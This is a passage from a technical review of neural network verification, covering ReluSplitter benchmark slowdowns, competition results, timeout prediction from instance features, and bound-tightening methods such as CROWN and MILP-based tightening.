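Li and Nguyen started from four benchmarks used in earlier competitions. ACAS Xu consists of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The MNIST benchmark uses fully connected digit classifiers, and Oval21 and SRI ResNet use convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Li and Nguyen first ran the verifiers on the original instances and kept only those solved within a reduced time limit.

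| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Instances kept | Limit for originals (s) | Limit for modified versions (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 156 | 60 | 180 |
| MNIST | 500–1,500 | 41 | 120 | 360 |
| Oval21 | 600–2,000 | 86 | 120 | 360 |
| SRI ResNet | 11,000 | 67 | 120 | 360 |

Each instance had two modified versions. For the destabilized version, ReluSplitter replaced the stably active neurons in the first ReLU layer of the fully connected networks and every filter in the first ReLU layer of the convolutional networks.

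The control version has the same number of neurons and layers but uses different parameters in the replacement. Its two neurons compute ReLU(s·z) and ReLU((1 − s)·z), where s is a random number between 0 and 1, and the merging neuron adds them. If a stably active neuron has z = 5 and s = 0.3, the two new neurons output 1.5 and 3.5, which add up to 5. Both new neurons are stably active whenever the original was, so the control measures how much verification slows down just because the network is larger and deeper.

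Li and Nguyen used four verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and Marabou. Because nnenum and Marabou often time out on convolutional networks, they tested those two only on ACAS Xu and MNIST. They repeated the process with five random seeds and used the median time for each instance.

They define slowdown as the time on the modified instance divided by the time on the original, minus one. A slowdown of 0 means no change, 1 means twice the time, and a negative value means the modified instance took less time.

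| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Destabilized, mean | Destabilized, median | Destabilized, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 55.59 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 5.72 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 3.91 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
| MNIST | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 | 19.04 |
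| MNIST | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 |
| MNIST | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 |

On average, destabilized networks were slower to verify than controls in all twelve rows. On the MNIST networks, their mean slowdown was between 5.4 and 11.6 for every verifier, while the controls' mean slowdown never exceeded 0.58. On these networks, extra neurons and layers alone therefore slowed verification far less than the replacement that adds instability.

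Destabilization made some instances too hard to solve within the time limit. Of the 41 destabilized MNIST instances, NeuralSAT solved all, nnenum timed out on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13. Li and Nguyen also reran 55 destabilized instances from Oval21 and SRI ResNet on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out. With a 20-minute limit, only seven became solvable. They describe this limit as ten times longer, but that is relative to the 120 seconds allowed for the original instances. The destabilized instances had already had 360 seconds, so their limit rose by a factor of 3.3.

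### Why the mean and the median differ

For α,β-CROWN on the MNIST networks, the mean slowdown is 11.6, but the median is 0.10, close to the control's 0.07. At least half of the instances therefore took at most 10% longer than before. The slowest instance contributes 3.6 of the 11.6, and the three timeouts together could account for up to 94% of the mean.

Li and Nguyen explain that they removed hard instances from the experiment but kept trivial ones. Most of the time on a trivial instance is spent loading libraries, starting the GPU and reading the files, which takes about as long for the destabilized network. The four-neuron example suggests another reason. If the bounds have enough margin, a slightly looser relaxation still proves the property after the same number of splits.

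The verifier stops at 360 seconds, which limits the slowdown that can be measured. An instance that originally took 100 seconds cannot show a slowdown above 2.6, and a slowdown of 185 is possible only if the original took less than two seconds. The extreme values therefore come from instances that were easy at first, and the mean understates the slowdown on harder ones.

The gap between mean and median slowdown also depends on the verifier. For nnenum on the MNIST networks, the median slowdown is 3.73, so a typical instance took almost five times as long. Adding the same neurons to these networks barely affected α,β-CROWN's running time on a typical instance.

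### Why ACAS Xu may be different

α,β-CROWN was hardly slower at all on ACAS Xu. Its mean slowdown was −0.02, and its largest was 0.46. The other three verifiers did slow down on these instances, so the small effect cannot come from the networks alone.

One possible reason is that ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN can split either neuron phases or the input region. If it split inputs on ACAS Xu, the number of unstable neurons would not limit the number of splits. In ReluSplitter's example, a single input split at x₁ = 2.5 makes both new neurons stable in the upper half, where z lies in [4.5, 7], so P is always active and Q always inactive. Li and Nguyen do not report which kind of split the verifier used, so this explanation is untested.

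The instances may also have needed so little search that a few extra splits didn't matter. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved many of the ACAS Xu properties in about two seconds each in the 2026 competition, though that was a newer version running on different hardware.

### What the control leaves open

In the fully connected networks, the control has the same function, number of neurons and number of layers as the destabilized network, which makes this a better test of cause than comparing separately trained networks. But the destabilized network has both more unstable neurons and a looser relaxation than the control. The relaxation is looser because the verifier has to relax P and Q, while it treats the control's new neurons exactly. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having more unstable neurons from the effect of the looser relaxation.

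Varying the offset τ could separate the effect of the number of unstable neurons from the effect of their relaxation error. The largest error from relaxing P or Q is (τ − l)(u − τ)/(u − l). In the example, an offset of 4.5 gives an error of 0.9375 and an offset of 3.01 gives about 0.01, but both add two unstable neurons. Moving the offset towards l would therefore keep the count fixed while making the added error as small as desired. If slowdown depended on the count alone, it would stay the same. ReluSplitter chooses the offset at random for fully connected networks, and Li and Nguyen do not report how slowdown varies with it. They also do not report how many unstable neurons each instance gained, so the results do not show whether adding more neurons causes longer delays.

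Replacing a stably inactive neuron would add unstable neurons without loosening the bound. Suppose z lies in [−4, −1] and the offset is −2. P and Q are both unstable, but interval arithmetic still places the pre-activation of M in [−4, −1], so the output of M is provably zero. P and Q then have no influence on the network's output, and a verifier does not need to split on them. In fully connected layers, ReluSplitter normally replaces stably active neurons because they usually matter more to the property. In convolutional layers it replaces whole filters, so some of the unstable neurons it adds may not make verification harder.

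The control is also weaker for the convolutional networks, because Li and Nguyen replaced every filter in the first layer, including those with unstable outputs. If an output z lies in [−1, 2], then 0.3z and 0.7z both cross zero, so the control has two unstable neurons where the original network had one. Li and Nguyen say that the control adds no unstable neurons, but this is true only where the original output was stable. ReluSplitter's own replacement can turn one unstable output into three unstable neurons, since M keeps the original bounds and is unstable too.

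This may help explain the results on SRI ResNet, where α,β-CROWN had a mean slowdown of 3.05 on the controls, about half its slowdown on the destabilized networks. It also timed out on some controls whose original and destabilized versions it solved efficiently. The search order may also have mattered. Since all three versions compute the same function, these timeouts show that network structure can affect running time as much as added instability does. Marabou, however, solved the MNIST controls about 23% faster on average than the original networks.

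### Results in two competitions

ReluSplitter instances became part of the annual verification competition in 2025. Li and Nguyen built the benchmark from instances of ACAS Xu, MNIST, Oval21 and Cifar Biasfield, and added destabilized versions with three times the time limit. The results do not separate the original and destabilized instances, so they cannot be used to calculate a slowdown.

In 2025 the benchmark was in the extended track, which contains benchmarks that fewer than half of the participating teams voted for. It had 220 instances, judging by the percentages in the results. In 2026 it moved to the regular track with 120 instances. The table shows how many instances each verifier solved, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

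| Verifier | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 171 (77.7%) | 120 (100%) |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 120 (100%) |
| NeuralSAT | no result | 108 (90.0%) |
| ACT | did not enter | 108 (90.0%) |
| PyRAT | 77 (35.0%) | 94 (78.3%) |
| Bright | did not enter | 82 (68.3%) |
| NNV | 4 (1.8%) | 57 (47.5%) |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | 52 (43.3%) |
| n2v | did not enter | 33 (27.5%) |
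| nnenum | 24 (10.9%) | no result |
| CORA | 6 (2.7%) | did not enter |

Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues used different sets of instances, so α,β-CROWN's rise from 77.7% to 100% is not a reliable measure of progress. The time limits probably also differed. The 2025 rules capped each benchmark at six hours, an average of at most 98 seconds for each of the 220 instances. The 2026 benchmark had six hours for 120 instances, an average of 180 seconds each.

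SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, settled 52 of the 120 instances from 2026 without branching. It attacks the network to find a counterexample, then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if these do not prove the property. It found counterexamples for all 24 false properties and proved 28 of the 96 true ones. The other 68 instances needed tighter bounds or a search, and both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a new verifier from Stony Brook University, settled all of them within the time limit.

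## Predicting timeouts from features of the instance

A user who gives a verifier ten minutes per image mostly wants to know whether that will be enough. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained models to predict, while a verifier is running, whether it will reach its time limit, so that runs that were unlikely to finish could be stopped early. The models could use about a dozen measurements, including the number of unstable ReLUs, which mattered little. If that number were the main predictor of running time, it should have helped predict timeouts even with the other measurements available.

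### Three verifiers and eleven benchmarks

The study used three verifiers based on branch and bound: α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval. α,β-CROWN and Oval process subproblems in batches on a GPU, while VeriNet spreads them over CPU cores and solves linear programs. Of the eleven benchmarks, four use MNIST, five use CIFAR-10, and the other two use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. VeriNet and Oval do not support every architecture, which leaves 27 pairs of verifier and benchmark. Each benchmark has between 500 and 980 instances, and each run had a limit of 600 seconds.

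Every 10 seconds, the method collects the current measurements, called features, and a model uses them to predict whether the run will time out. If it predicts a timeout with at least 99% confidence, the method stops the run and records the instance as undecided. Kaulen and colleagues first ran every instance to the end and saved the features at each check, then simulated the early stops on the saved data.

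Each model is a random forest of 200 decision trees, and each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. The trees' combined vote gives the prediction and its confidence. Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate forest for each combination of check, benchmark and verifier, and always tested it on instances left out of its training data.

### What the models could measure

Some features describe the instance before the search starts and stay fixed:

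- The prediction margin is the gap between the two highest class scores on the original image.
- The attack margin is the same gap on the most damaging image that a quick attack could find.
- The first bounds are the limits on the lowest margin that the verifier computes before any split. α,β-CROWN and Oval then compute a tighter set, which is a further feature.
- For VeriNet, the share of output constraints that the first linear programs settle takes the place of the tighter bounds.
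- The unstable count enters as an absolute number, not as a share of all ReLUs.

Other features describe the search and change at each check. They include the number of subproblems created, the number bounded, the share settled, the depth of the tree, and the current bounds on the lowest margin. For the two GPU verifiers, the models also use the number of finished batches and the time the last one took.

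In the four-neuron network with its original threshold, the output at the centre of the square is 5, a good attack finds an output of 1, the root bound is −0.5 and three neurons are unstable. After the split on a, the tree has depth 1 and one of its two branches is settled, but the lower bound is still −0.5.

### How well the models predicted timeouts

On average, the models identified 84% of timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the instances that the verifier would have solved. The method reduced running time by 64%. The table shows the results for α,β-CROWN. The last column is from a separate experiment, described below, in which a model predicted the running time itself.

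| Benchmark | Instances | Solved without early stopping | Timeouts identified (%) | Solvable instances stopped (%) | Running time used (%) | R² for running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 960 | 868 | 95 | 0 | 70 | 0.88 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 947 | 767 | 99 | 0 | 43 | 0.87 |
| MNIST Conv Big | 929 | 918 | 43 | 0 | 68 | −8.10 |
| MNIST Conv Small | 980 | 979 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.00 |
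| ResNet 2B | 703 | 619 | 98 | 0 | 28 | 0.54 |
| Marabou | 500 | 193 | 99 | 10 | 5 | −0.13 |
| Oval21 | 500 | 210 | 98 | 5 | 15 | 0.56 |
| ViT | 500 | 251 | 98 | 0 | 5 | 0.59 |
| SRI ResNet A | 500 | 198 | 100 | 2 | 7 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 99 | 2 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 421 | 99 | 0 | 31 | 0.51 |

The reported averages give each of the 27 pairs equal weight, however long its runs took. Early stopping cut total GPU time by 77%, from about 1,072 to 242 hours. Across all pairs, the verifiers solved 13,348 instances without early stopping and 41 fewer (0.3%) with it. The 5% figure is much higher because it covers only instances that were still running at the first check, and the verifiers had already solved most of the others by then.

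Some of the percentages rest on very few instances. On Conv Small, α,β-CROWN left only one of 980 instances unsolved, and the method wrongly stopped ten others. On the Marabou benchmark (a CIFAR-10 network, not the verifier of the same name), each verifier solved only 11 to 15 instances after the first ten seconds. VeriNet left 324 instances there unsolved, so always predicting a timeout would be right at least 95% of the time, compared with 93% for the trained models.

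The 99% threshold keeps more solvable instances than a lower threshold would, but saves less time. Lowering it to 50% cuts the total for α,β-CROWN from 71 to 35 GPU hours, but the method then loses 160 solvable instances instead of 17.

### The state of the search mattered most

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a model's prediction among its features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Kaulen and colleagues computed these values for every prediction. As a second check, they repeated all the experiments with one feature removed at a time.

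For α,β-CROWN, the most important features were the number of subproblems created, the number already bounded and the current lower bound. Without them, the method needed much more running time. For VeriNet, the most important were the number of bounded subproblems and the share of settled ones. For Oval, they were the size and depth of the tree and the number and duration of batches. Bounds computed before the search mainly influenced predictions at the early checks.

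The number of unstable neurons had little importance for predicting timeouts of α,β-CROWN or VeriNet, the two verifiers for which Kaulen and colleagues discuss it. This number sets the maximum depth of the search tree, and they suppose it mattered little because the 600-second time limit was too short to explore the whole tree.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a verifier bounds 10,000 subproblems per second. In 600 seconds it bounds six million, enough for a complete tree of depth 21. It would run out of time at about the same depth on an instance with 100 unstable ReLUs as on one with 300, so the difference between their maximum depths would not matter.

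The explanation covers only the count's role as a cap on depth. More unstable ReLUs can also loosen the relaxation and slow down each step, even if the verifier never reaches the cap. Other features could capture both effects, since the first bounds reflect how loose the relaxation is and the batch times reflect how long each step takes. All the runs had the same time limit, so the data cannot show whether the count would matter more with a longer one.

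The two fully connected MNIST benchmarks, 5×100 and 8×100, come closest to the setting of the original MILP study. On both benchmarks, α,β-CROWN spent up to 240 seconds refining the problem with a MILP solver. Even so, the most important features were the bounds and attack results from before the search, which measure how close the property is to failing. Removing the attack margin in particular led to longer running times and fewer solved instances.

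### Predicting the time itself

Kaulen and colleagues also trained forests to predict the running time in seconds, using only the features available after ten seconds. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a model worse than that.

R² was 0.88 for α,β-CROWN on 5×100 and 0.87 on 8×100, but R² was negative for five of the 27 pairs, all on Conv Big and Marabou. The lowest value was −8.10, for α,β-CROWN on Conv Big. Only one instance there finished between the first check and the time limit, so the model had almost no variation in running time to learn from.

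Even the good scores partly measure timeout prediction. A run that reaches the limit counts as 600 seconds, however much longer it needed, so a model can improve its score a lot just by separating timeouts from solved instances. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the time predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful. König (2025) includes the same study, with slightly revised figures, in the doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, and concludes that predicting the exact running time of a new instance seems impossible, although timeouts are predictable.

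### One network per model

Each benchmark in the study has a single network. When a competition benchmark had several, Kaulen and colleagues chose the one with the most timeouts. They trained separate forests for each benchmark, so the weights, architecture and training method were the same for every instance in a forest's data. The radius was also fixed, except on Oval21 and SRI ResNet A, where it varied from image to image.

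The unstable count could therefore vary only with the image or, on those two benchmarks, with the radius. Tjeng and colleagues' claim was about differences between networks. If a measurement varies much more between networks than between images, it can be useful for comparing networks but nearly useless for comparing images on one network. The study does not report how much the counts varied within each benchmark.

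The results are therefore good evidence that, for a single network, the unstable count adds little to the other features in predicting which images will time out. They don't show whether the count helps predict which of two networks is harder to verify. Testing that would require a single model trained on many networks, with the unstable count among its features.

### Easy instances and overlapping features

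The evaluation also leaves out instances that finished within ten seconds, since there is no point predicting a timeout after the run has ended. Several benchmarks had already removed easy instances. ViT, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet exclude every instance that an attack or an incomplete method can solve, and the Oval21 procedure looks for a radius at which both fail.

This changes what the feature importances measure. In the MILP study, the median image needed no search on four of the five main networks, and such images would mostly be missing here. The unstable count might help to separate them from images that need a long search, but the models had the harder task of predicting which of the remaining difficult instances would finish in time.

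Overlap between features makes their importance scores harder to interpret. If two features carry the same information, Shapley values split the credit between them, and removing either one changes nothing because the model can use the other. The first lower bound and the unstable count probably overlap, because the relaxation loses accuracy only at unstable ReLUs. A low score for the count shows that the model can do without it when it has the other features, but the count could still predict timeouts on its own. Training a model on the count alone would test this.

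Features measured during the search can also hide the effect of unstable ReLUs. If more unstable ReLUs cause a verifier to create more subproblems, then after 100 seconds the model can use the number of subproblems instead of the unstable ReLU count. The count could then have a large effect on running time and still have a low importance score. Comparing it with search features is also a poor test of its value as a forecast, because only the count is available before the search starts.

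### The same test with a MILP solver

An earlier study, Kareem's *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification* (2023), tested many features of single instances on one network from the original MILP study. The network has one layer of 500 ReLUs and took much longer to verify in the original study than its unstable count suggested. Kareem encoded all 10,000 MNIST test images as MILPs with MIPVerify, at radius 0.1 and with a time limit of 9,600 seconds. With its default settings, the solver Gurobi proved 6,505 images robust, found counterexamples for 837 and timed out on 2,658.

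In a network with a single hidden layer, the number of binary variables almost equals the number of truly unstable ReLUs. Kareem extracted hundreds of features from each MILP, including measures of its size and statistics from solving the root node, and trained random forests to predict the solve time.

The predictions were poor. The ten most important features were mostly statistics about the bounds on variables, the constants in the constraints and the gap between the solver's best solution and its best bound. The number of binary variables was not in the top ten for any of the four solver configurations Kareem tried. The top-ranked features may partly reflect this number, so the overlap problem applies here too.

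Predicting timeouts worked somewhat better. The forest was right for 84% of images with the larger set of features and 78% with the smaller set, while always predicting no timeout would be right for 73%. The features predicted the solver's answer much better than its running time. Among images that the solver settled, the forest predicted with 98% accuracy whether the network was robust.

Kareem mainly aimed to choose the fastest of the four Gurobi configurations for each image. The automatic selector never outperformed using the best single configuration for every image, which is consistent with the weak time predictions.

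### Five hundred networks

Ziliaskopoulos and Smith (2025), in *Quantifying Factor Impacts on Exact Neural Network Verification with Mathematical Programming*, trained 500 feed-forward networks and verified each by solving a MILP. They varied the number of hidden layers, the neurons per layer, the regularisation method and the number of training epochs, and trained all 100 combinations with five random seeds each. For each network, they measured the time taken to train it, build its MILP and solve it.

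The number of unstable neurons is not one of the four factors. Their conference abstract reports that bounds from linear programs were tighter than interval bounds, and that they "improved neuron stability" and made solving easier, so they assessed stability in some form. But the abstract does not give the number of unstable neurons or relate it to solve time across the 500 networks.

That comparison would be valuable because the design already separates the other influences. Regularisation, for instance, can change both the number of unstable neurons and the sparsity of the weights, as it did in the training experiments. With a count of unstable neurons for each network, a statistical model could estimate how much regularisation still affects solve time among networks with similar counts. If little of the effect remained, the count would summarise it well; otherwise, something else would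 have to explain the rest.

Ziliaskopoulos and Smith also report in their abstract that a new solving strategy, not a change in the networks, cut the average share of timeouts from 59% to 5%. If so, the share of timeouts depends heavily on the solving method as well as the network, as it did when Tjeng and colleagues compared solvers.

### Later comparisons across networks

Troxell and colleagues used their VeriStress-GT benchmark to compare timeouts across many networks and five verifiers. The benchmark contains 225 instances built to be provably robust, and they added 120 from two existing benchmarks. They calculated how well each of their five measures of difficulty separates instances that time out from instances that a verifier solves. While choosing the measures, they replaced the number of unstable ReLUs with the unstable fraction to avoid depending on network size, although equal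 fractions can stand for very different numbers of unstable ReLUs. They dropped the number of parameters because it does not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones.

For the two existing benchmarks, Troxell and colleagues explain the hardest instances using measures other than unstable ReLUs. In the MNIST benchmark, the gap between the interval bound and the lowest margin found by sampling was several orders of magnitude larger for the last 16 instances than for the others. In Oval21, a group of seven instances that at most two verifiers could prove had margins that were sensitive to more than 1,000 input coordinates at once. These explanations fit the timeouts, but they do not rule out a contribution from unstable ReLUs.

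In one family of their instances, the networks contain pairs of unstable ReLUs, and at least one ReLU in each pair is active for every input. A verifier that relaxes the two separately misses this connection, much as it does with the neuron pairs that ReluSplitter adds. PyRAT proved all 14 instances in an average of 21 seconds, while α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two. The unstable fraction does not depend on the verifier, so it cannot explain these differences.

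*Verified SHAP* (2026) uses branch and bound for a related task, computing guaranteed bounds on the Shapley values of a network's inputs. It measures cost in branches instead of seconds to compare networks fairly. Across networks trained on tabular data, the width of the first bounds correlated strongly with the number of branches needed to narrow them to a chosen precision. Because the search ends at that precision and not with a proof, the result may not carry over directly to robustness verification. However, it agrees with the findings on α,β-CROWN's MILP phase, where the bounds computed before the search were among the best predictors.

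## Tightening bounds before the search starts

A verifier can lower the unstable count U before the search starts by spending more time on tightening the bounds. At best, only the truly unstable ReLUs remain. The main methods, from fastest to slowest, are interval arithmetic, linear bound propagation (CROWN), its optimised form (α-CROWN), linear programs and MILPs.

### Linear bound propagation

In the four-neuron network, interval arithmetic leaves c = 3.5 − A − B unstable because it bounds A and B separately. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which avoids this error by expressing every bound in terms of the inputs. CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line is y = αx, with any slope α from 0 to 1.

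For the lower bound on c, the calculation has four steps:

1. A and B have negative weights in c, so a lower limit on c needs upper limits on A and B. These are A ≤ a/2 + 1 and B ≤ b/2 + 1.
2. Substituting them gives c ≥ 1.5 − (a + b)/2.
3. Substituting a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ gives c ≥ 1.5 − x₁. The input x₂ has cancelled out.
4. Since x₁ is at most 1, c is at least 0.5.

The ReLU on c is therefore stably active, and no solver was needed to prove it. The same steps give d a lower bound of −0.5, so d remains unstable and U is three, as with the triangle relaxation.

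The verifier repeats this calculation for every neuron, going back through all earlier layers each time. For a network with m layers of n neurons, the work grows in proportion to m²n³, so doubling the width multiplies the work by eight. Even so, Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

CROWN sets the slope α of the lower line to 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. The area is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right, so the total changes linearly with α and is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. The earlier Fast-Lin method gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On networks with four to seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues certified radii 19% to 26% larger with CROWN's rule than with Fast-Lin's.

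### Optimising the slopes

The slope with the smallest area does not always give the best bound. An upper limit on c requires lower limits on A and B. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so the smallest-area rule picks a slope of 1 for each, which gives c ≤ 3.5 − a − b = 3.5 − 2x₁ ≤ 5.5. This is worse than the interval bound of 3.5. With both slopes at 0, the bound is 3.5, which is exact.

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) improved the slopes step by step with gradients on a GPU, a method called α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the optimisation at any point. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also leaves the slope adjustable.

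The four-neuron network shows that better slopes can make a property provable without branching, even though U stays at 3. The lower bound on d is −0.5 and its upper bound is much larger, so CROWN uses the line D ≥ d and obtains C + D ≥ c + d ≥ 2 − 2x₁ ≥ 0. A slope of 0 gives the line D ≥ 0 and the bound C + D ≥ c ≥ 0.5. To prove that C + D is greater than 0.25, a verifier with CROWN's slopes would have to branch, while one with optimised slopes would not.

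If the intermediate bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give the same output bound as a linear program with the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN can do better because its slopes also affect the intermediate bounds, and tighter intermediate bounds make the relaxation tighter. A linear program must keep l and u fixed, since treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. Xu and colleagues report that their optimisation can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

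They also tested how much this speed helps inside a search by comparing their verifier with an earlier one that used the same basic rule for choosing splits but solved a linear program for each subproblem. On an easy set of CIFAR-10 properties, their verifier explored over four times as many branches on average (2,589 compared with 585) but was 44 times faster (11.9 seconds compared with 522.5).

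### One optimisation problem per bound

The progressive tightening procedure of Tjeng and colleagues solves linear programs only for neurons that interval arithmetic leaves unstable. Solving them for every neuron takes two linear programs per neuron, and Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* that this computation scales badly for deep and large networks.

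No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can produce tighter bounds than linear programs that tighten every layer in turn. This limit, known as the convex relaxation barrier, also applies to α-CROWN, which can produce tighter bounds than a linear program only when that program starts from loose intermediate bounds and never improves them.

Computing each bound with a MILP that keeps the binary variables of earlier layers avoids the convex relaxation barrier. Each MILP can be as hard as a verification problem, so *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* includes only a window of the last few layers before the neuron, and uses the bounds it already has for the layers before that. On one instance, a window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three stabilised almost as many as MILPs over all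 earlier layers.

### Why errors grow with depth

Interval arithmetic ignores the dependencies between a neuron's inputs, and large weights multiply the resulting error. If the absolute weights into every neuron add up to 2 and every ReLU is active, the bounds double in width at each layer and are 1,024 times as wide after ten layers, even if the true range is much narrower.

CROWN and linear programs give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, but their errors still build up. Relaxing one layer widens the bounds in the next, which makes the triangle relaxation there looser. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) found in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that, in a network with ten hidden layers, linear programs made the last layer's bounds roughly 100 times narrower than interval arithmetic did. The bounds still grew exponentially from layer to layer.

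### What each method settles and costs

The rolling-horizon study compared five methods on fully connected MNIST networks from the verification competition, with 256 ReLUs in each hidden layer. After each method had computed its bounds, Gurobi solved the final MILP. The two steps shared a limit of 20 minutes per instance. The table gives means per instance, except in the last column, which counts the instances settled out of 85. The root bound is that of the final MILP.

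| Bounding method | Unstable ReLUs | Width of bounds | Root bound | Bounding time (s) | Solve time (s) | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | −25,232 | 3.5 | 709 | 37 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | −1,169 | 3.5 | 346 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | −578 | 4.9 | 341 | 61 |
| MILP, all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | −0.64 | 121 | 81 | 79 |
| MILP, window of layers | 102 | 12.4 | −24.8 | 90 | 65 | 80 |

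Replacing intervals with CROWN removed more than half of the unstable ReLUs without measurably increasing the runtime. The MILPs removed about 60% of the unstable ReLUs that α-CROWN had left, and the two minutes of bounding saved more than four minutes of solving.

The bounding times in the table understate how much computation the MILPs used, because the first three methods ran on one GPU while the MILPs ran on 512 processor threads. If all the threads were busy throughout, 121 seconds amounts to about 17 hours of thread time per instance. Each MILP had a 30-second limit, which may explain why the window gave slightly narrower bounds than the full network, because a solver gets further on smaller problems in the same time.

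The mean solve times mostly reflect how many instances timed out. One timeout at 1,200 seconds adds about 14 seconds to a mean over 85 instances, so one extra timeout accounts for most of the 16-second gap between the two MILP methods. The table therefore cannot show whether α-CROWN's tighter bounds reduced the solve time on instances that both methods solved.

Zhong and colleagues' measurements support the view that α-CROWN improves the relaxation more than it reduces the number of unstable neurons. On every network where they ran both methods, except the fully connected one, α-CROWN left at most about 3% fewer unstable neurons than CROWN and took 6 to 18 times as long.

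### When expensive bounds paid off on 96 networks

In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) studied when tightening bounds is worth the time. They trained 96 fully connected MNIST classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, two kinds of regularisation at three strengths each, and four thresholds below which they set weights to zero. They computed bounds for every neuron once with linear programs and once with MILPs, with a limit of one hour per bound.

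The linear-program bounds were close to the MILP bounds. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, a linear-program bound was twice as large as the MILP bound. The relative difference grew exponentially with depth. Linear programs took much less time than MILPs, and their running time depended less on how sparse the network was.

Badilla and colleagues tested how the bounds affected the search, using one network of each architecture and ten images, one per digit. At radius 0.18, they gave Gurobi an hour to find the perturbed image that most favoured a wrong answer. They compared the two sets of bounds with a third, "naive" set, which uses a single formula for each layer: the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron, times the largest upper bound in the previous layer, plus the largest absolute bias. In the four-neuron network, this gives 2 × 2 + 3.5 = 7.5 for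 both c and d, so each lies between −7.5 and 7.5.

The study does not report how many neurons each method stabilised, but the naive bounds cannot prove any ReLU stable. Their formula limits the absolute value of a pre-activation, so the lower bound is always minus the upper bound.

On the shallower networks, naive bounds worked about as well as the others, even though they don't fix the phase of any neuron. Gurobi narrowed the gap between its best solution and best bound to within 1% with all three sets of bounds. This may be partly because MILP solvers tighten bounds themselves before searching, so Gurobi may have fixed some binary variables on its own. On the network with two layers of 800 neurons, linear-program bounds gave better results than MILP bounds, although they took much less time to compute. MILP bounds were best only on the deepest networks.

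Across all instances, Gurobi solved the most to optimality with MILP bounds, but it reached an optimality gap of 1% or less more often with linear-program bounds. Neither measure quite matches what verification requires, because a verifier only has to establish whether a wrong class can outscore the correct one, and it can often do that long before the gap closes to 1%.

Badilla and colleagues left the bounding time out of the one-hour limit because its importance depends on how many times the user will solve the MILP. This favours the slower bounding methods in their comparison. Bounds that hold for all images can be reused for thousands of properties, but a user who checks only one property has to make up the bounding time in a single solve. Badilla and colleagues suggest computing bounds with linear programs as a general rule, or using naive bounds in the first layers, linear programs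 in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers.

### Tightening on 1,080 networks

Plate and colleagues measured the share of stable neurons directly, but for a task other than verification. They trained networks to imitate three mathematical functions of two inputs, then used Gurobi to find the input that minimises each network's output. Gurobi searches the function's whole domain instead of a small neighbourhood of one image. It also has to find the exact minimum, whereas a verifier can discard a subproblem as soon as its bound is above zero. Their 1,080 networks had one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. Two thirds used a clipped ReLU, which also has a maximum output and needs two binary variables.

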